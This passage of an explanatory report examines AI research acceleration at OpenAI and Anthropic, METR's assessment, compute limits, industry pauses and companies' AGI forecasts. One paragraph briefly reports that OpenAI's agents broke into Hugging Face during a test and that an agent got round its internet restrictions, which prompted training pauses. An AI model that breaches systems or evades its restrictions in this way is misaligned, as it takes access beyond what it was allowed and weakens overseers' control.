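OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives direct evidence from the company's own research. It estimates that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate without help roughly doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose even more on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these two results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a rough time horizon for real research work.

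| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, almost as fast as on METR's tests, but it started from a much lower level. At that rate it would reach 167 hours in mid-2029, two years later than the most favourable extrapolation of METR's data. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, but that estimate is less certain because it requires extending the curve well below the two-hour tasks in the data.

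Naam also estimates that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success is about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that Google's is nine minutes. Converting general benchmark scores into a METR-style horizon gives a figure 33 times as long for OpenAI. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would have to double nine times to reach a working month. That would take until late 2029 if it doubled every four months, and until early 2032 if it doubled every seven.

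Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. A METR task takes longer for a newcomer than for an employee who knows the code, and Naam cites estimates that the difference can be tenfold. Researchers probably also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. These are good reasons not to treat 16 minutes as the limit of AI's usefulness, but they do not explain why success rates vary so much by type of work: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work agents report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

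In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Given the success rates for October, the intern must need a lot of help with such tasks.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. The best evidence on this comes from METR's visit to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on interviews with staff and internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

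The main measurement is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers.

There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution:

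- **Other developers.** METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.
- **The starting period.** Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement.
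- **Other inputs.** Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.
- **Secrecy.** Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80 per cent figure.

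Staff estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain on part of the work need not do much for the whole. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at a share *s* of their work and changes nothing else, overall speed rises by a factor of

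1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/12)

A doubling implies that *s* is about 55 per cent. Even unlimited speed on that share would raise the factor only to 2.2, so further acceleration would have to come from the remaining 45 per cent.

OpenAI's researchers gave a more modest valuation. When asked what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40 per cent. If output is proportional to staff, a team that would accept this trade expects agents to make it about 1.7 times as productive. Asked separately about computing power, they answered 30 per cent, which implies about 1.4 times.

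Anthropic's own account has changed less than the headlines suggest. Its automation index put the share of AI research that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models rated it. In its public risk report the same month, Anthropic said AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. This threshold matters because Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal development closely, before AI produces two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

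The private version of the risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is therefore poor evidence that AI has little effect on research.

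### Will the acceleration continue?

If progress became twice as fast and stayed at that pace, later dates would come forward, but progress would not run away. The mid-2029 date from METR's 80 per cent horizon assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months. If the pace doubled from December 2026, that date would move to spring 2028. Halving the recent trend's four-month doubling time as well would probably count the same acceleration twice, because that trend already includes whatever help AI has given.

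Runaway progress would require acceleration that sustains itself. Tadepalli's simulations gave this about even odds, and the result depended mostly on how quickly AI gets more research out of the same computing power. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten.

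He also describes two 2026 papers that Tom Cunningham co-wrote. One compares AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. Many AI workers will soon pick all the low apples, and progress will then depend on how fast their reach improves. The other paper also separates what AI can do from how efficiently it does it, and focuses on measuring how strongly progress responds to each. AI's success on long, checkable tasks could come mostly from solving the easier problems, which are the low apples in this comparison.

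The time each round of improvement takes is another limit, as Ord argues. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If each model helped to build the next, the rounds are already short and would soon be hard to shorten further.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

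### Chips, power and pauses

A shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress without stopping it. According to the retrospective on Cotra's forecast, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would take 2.2 times as long to double. If task length depends on effective computation in a stable way, its doubling time would then rise from four months to nearly nine. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need computers to test new ideas.

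Supply limits weaken the case for 2028 and later more than the case for 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so companies have already started building most of the capacity for 2027. Some of the recent improvement may come from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which used little of it a few years ago. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, the computing power it uses can grow only as fast as the total supply.

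Developers could also slow down deliberately, and in 2026 some did for short periods. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a further pause covering training and most tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

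On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. The companies' support is voluntary.

By early December there was little sign of a lasting slowdown. OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. It had promised to resume the paused training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and the releases do not prove that every paused run has restarted. But the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose by 62 per cent between September and October, so research had not stopped. OpenAI has also proposed that companies publish how well their models predict text, to monitor the industry's pace.

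A pause of a few weeks delays the extrapolated dates by only a few weeks, far less than the ten months between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. Ruling out 2028 would require most of the leading companies to join a pause of a year or more, or to accept a lasting limit on the size of training runs.

### From capable AI to 10 per cent growth

A forecast of very capable AI in 2027 or 2028 depends on current trends continuing for another year or two at a few companies that are spending heavily to sustain them. Economic growth of 10 per cent by then would also require millions of firms to reorganise their work almost immediately.

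Timing alone makes it difficult for growth to reach 10 per cent by 2028. For US growth to be 10 per cent in 2028, average output over the year would have to be 10 per cent higher than in 2027. If AI became 80 per cent reliable at month-long tasks in early 2028, as the faster extrapolation implies, firms would have to adopt it and raise output within months. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth passes 10 per cent only near the end of 2028, even though the scenario assumes that AI is already spreading rapidly in 2027.

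Cost is another obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Matching that for the roughly 100 million Americans in cognitive jobs would cost about $60 trillion a year, nearly twice US GDP. Most jobs would need far less, and prices are falling, but the cost per worker would have to fall almost fortyfold to bring the total down to 5 per cent of GDP. An AI company can justify spending $600,000 on a researcher because a better model is worth billions to it, but an accountancy firm could not justify spending that much on an accountant.

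Automated research could reduce that cost, but only after the research had succeeded and companies had built enough chips to run the resulting AI. Even then, licensing rules, physical work and slow reorganisation would limit growth, as they do today.

The probabilities of the steps also multiply. Suppose someone gives each of the four steps a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028 if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of AI that can do most AI research is then 36 per cent, and the chance of the whole sequence is only 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and 60 per cent is generous for the last step, since the economy would have to adopt AI within months of its invention.

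## Why do AI companies give different dates?

AI companies give different dates largely because they are forecasting different events. OpenAI has a target date for an automated researcher, Anthropic expects AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners, and the leaders of Google DeepMind forecast human-level intelligence. People also disagree about when the same event will happen. Almost none of the dates are for 10 per cent economic growth.

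### What each company has said

| Who and when | What must happen | Date and probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028, no probability | Company target |
| Anthropic, on its website | AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can work for days or weeks | "In the next few years" | Company position |
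| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" runs in a data centre | Roughly 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Personal view |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal view |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | AGI | "Close", no date | Company position |
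| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029, no probability | Personal view |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 65% by 2028 | Personal view |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, February 2026 | AI can do most professional work at a computer | By August 2027, no probability | Personal view |
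| Satya Nadella, Microsoft, early 2025 | Rich countries grow by 10% a year | No date | Personal view |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no date | Company position |
| Elon Musk, xAI, January 2026 | AI is smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Personal view |

The best-documented entries come from OpenAI's post on research acceleration and Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). Amodei gave his odds to Dwarkesh Patel, Suleyman spoke to the Financial Times, and Musk spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's position, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports on Hassabis's interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine. Legg's 65 per cent is less reliably sourced because it comes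 from a single news report by Inc. Russia.

### Matching the events

The forecasts for automated AI research are close together. If Clark's probability rises steadily during 2028, it passes 50 per cent around the end of August, five months after OpenAI's target. But his milestone is harder, since OpenAI's automated researcher would still have human supervisors. Clark expects an easier version first, within a year or two, in which a smaller model trains its successor.

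Hassabis and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, both mention 2028, but their forecasts for human-level AI differ when compared for the same event. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expects "full AGI", which could develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after "minimal AGI", or between 2031 and 2034.

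Hassabis's definition is much closer to full AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He therefore expects full AGI two to six years earlier than Legg does, unless Legg has since moved his date earlier.

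Clark's views show why neither kind of date can be used as a growth forecast. He sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but he expects weak links in the economy, such as drug trials, to slow its effects, and demand for AI to exceed the supply of computing power. His forecast is therefore compatible with ordinary growth in 2028, and he gives no probability for 10 per cent growth in his newsletter.

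Amodei makes a similar distinction when he decides how much computing power to buy. He is more confident about when the technology will arrive than about when customers will pay for it. He told Patel that a company that bought enough computing power for the fastest possible revenue growth could go bankrupt if that growth came a year late.

Musk is the exception. In December 2025 he predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months.

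### What current methods lack

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how much today's AI is missing. Clark thinks AI research mostly requires patient engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. AI could therefore keep improving itself without much creativity, though more slowly than it would with original ideas.

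He supports this with test results. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. In an Anthropic test of making a small model train faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times.

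Other results in the same essay are less impressive. When AI systems had to improve small language models through further training, the best scored 25 to 28 per cent, while human researchers' versions scored 51 per cent. Mathematicians who directed a Google system at about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős obtained 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. Clark gives automated AI research only a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 because AI has not been shown to be creative in this way. He says that if it has not arrived by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental deficiency.

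Hassabis sees more gaps, and said in April 2026 that AI still could not learn continuously from experience, remember reliably over long tasks or reason consistently. These weaknesses matter less in AI research than in most jobs, because many AI experiments produce a score that a machine can check. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to automate AI research before it reaches AGI in Hassabis's sense.

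But his list of gaps does not determine his date. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years, and he gave the same range that December. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. The middle of his range had moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029 in ten months, though the size of the change is uncertain because news outlets report his earlier forecasts differently. He explained in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

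### Do insiders know something that outsiders don't?

Companies can test models months before the public sees them, so their staff may have good reasons for predicting early dates. METR's visit to Anthropic was a rare test of this. After METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, some independent forecasters changed their dates sharply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

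Most of the information was already public, however. Thezvi points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold acceleration alongside Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A later document, for its Haiku 5.5 model, gave 1.7. Adding unreleased models raised the figure to only 1.9. The choice of method makes a larger difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

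Outsiders seem to have changed their forecasts mainly because METR confirmed a claim by Anthropic that they had not believed. Clark also says he based his forecast primarily on public information, though he works at Anthropic and cannot easily set aside what he sees there.

Private knowledge may still matter for forecasting what happens next. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. But METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's, who had seen the withheld material, were both very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

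### Who chooses to work at these companies

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. A decade before he helped to found DeepMind, Legg predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, so his forecast cannot have started as a way to promote the company. He still expected AGI around 2028 in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Sceptics can also leave such companies. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company with a different approach.

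The effect seems weaker among staff below the top executives. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, about half of the AI experts worked for AI companies, yet the experts as a group considered rapid progress by 2030 only slightly more likely than the economists did. But the survey's scenario also required very capable robots, which most executives' forecasts do not, and the most optimistic staff may not have taken part. Even so, an executive's date may not represent what the company's employees believe.

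### Money, politics and customers

An early date can help a company raise money. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and investors would welcome evidence of rapid progress. But Anthropic also withheld much of that evidence, and Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His warnings don't rule out a financial motive, because critics could call them advertising for a powerful product.

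Hassabis moved his forecast by several years even though Google can pay for DeepMind from its own profits, so the need for outside investment does not explain his dates well. He does admit to a political motive for his language, and told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently.

Anthropic's statements from March 2025 show how the wording can change with the audience. In its submission to the US government, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic told the public that it expected such systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The website presented the earliest plausible date as the expected one and narrowed the window. Both texts supported requests for government action, including tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of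 new power for AI by 2027.

Evidence that executives choose later dates to calm their customers is harder to find. Nadella's demanding test for AGI would suit Microsoft, which sells office software by per-employee subscription, because customers who expected AI to replace their staff might buy fewer subscriptions. But Nadella gives no date, so this explanation is speculation.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

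For years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial interest in the definition of AGI. Under their contract, Microsoft's rights covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist on a demanding definition. The contract was still in force when Nadella proposed his growth test in February 2025.

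In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. The companies changed the contract again in April 2026, and the payments now continue until 2030 regardless of what the technology can do.

The old contract could explain why each company preferred a particular definition, but there is little sign it influenced OpenAI's dates. OpenAI didn't declare AGI while doing so would have limited Microsoft's rights. Its March 2028 target is for an automated researcher rather than AGI, and the target did not change when the payments stopped depending on AGI.

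### Predictions that have come due

| Prediction | Due | Result by early December 2026 | Whose measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single person | 2025 | Missed | Musk gave a later date in January 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Met at Anthropic and some other companies, unproven for software in general | Amodei's own account |
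| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, on a modest definition | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met, still open | No agreed test |
| Musk, December 2025: double-digit growth | December 2026 to June 2027 | Not met, still open | GDP, which last grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the US |
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 | Not met, still open | No agreed test |

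OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern shows how a company can meet a deadline while the meaning of the goal remains unclear. The Information reported in October 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026. In March 2026, the goal was an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks lasting a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). When OpenAI announced success that September, the description had changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction".

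Human interns also work under direction, so the definition is defensible. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI also reported that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. No outside organisation has verified how often the intern can finish a task of several days with little help.

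Anthropic's forecast has a few months left to come true, and its strongest support comes from mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and has been open since 1859. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed independent technical checks by 27 November, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not yet recognised the result.

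Even if the proof stands, Anthropic's 2025 definition requires much more. The AI must be able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can, and control laboratory equipment. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

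Anthropic now uses a looser description on its website, with "many fields" instead of "most disciplines" and "the next few years" instead of a date. Anyone assessing the forecast in 2027 should use the 2025 wording.

In 2024 Musk expected AI to surpass any individual human within about a year, and in January 2026 he expected it within one or two years. Because the predicted wait has hardly shrunk, outsiders have little reason to rely on his next date. He has also never specified a test, so he could declare success whenever he liked.

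### What to ask before relying on a company's date

When a company gives a date, its leaders consider the event plausible enough to plan for, but they may not consider it likely. When OpenAI announced its research targets in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "totally fail" to meet them.

Heavy spending doesn't prove that a company expects superintelligence early, either. Zuckerberg argued in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk for Meta than being unprepared if superintelligence came early. A company that thinks this way will build for 2028 even if its leaders think 2032 is more likely.

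A change in one person's forecast is more informative than the date itself, provided the definition stays the same. Legg's increase from 50 to 65 per cent, if the report is accurate, suggests that the past year's progress was faster than he expected. But when several executives change their forecasts in the same direction, those changes are no more independent of one another than surveys and prediction platforms are.

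Before relying on a date, it is worth asking:

- What exactly must happen, and who will decide whether it has?
- Is the date a forecast, a target or the earliest plausible time?
- How likely does the speaker think it is, and does "by 2028" include 2028? In Clark's forecast, that year doubles the probability from 30 to 60 per cent.
- Does the forecast assume that nobody pauses or slows development?
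- What did the same person predict before, and did they later change the definition?
- Does the date refer to what AI can do, how widely people use it, or economic growth?
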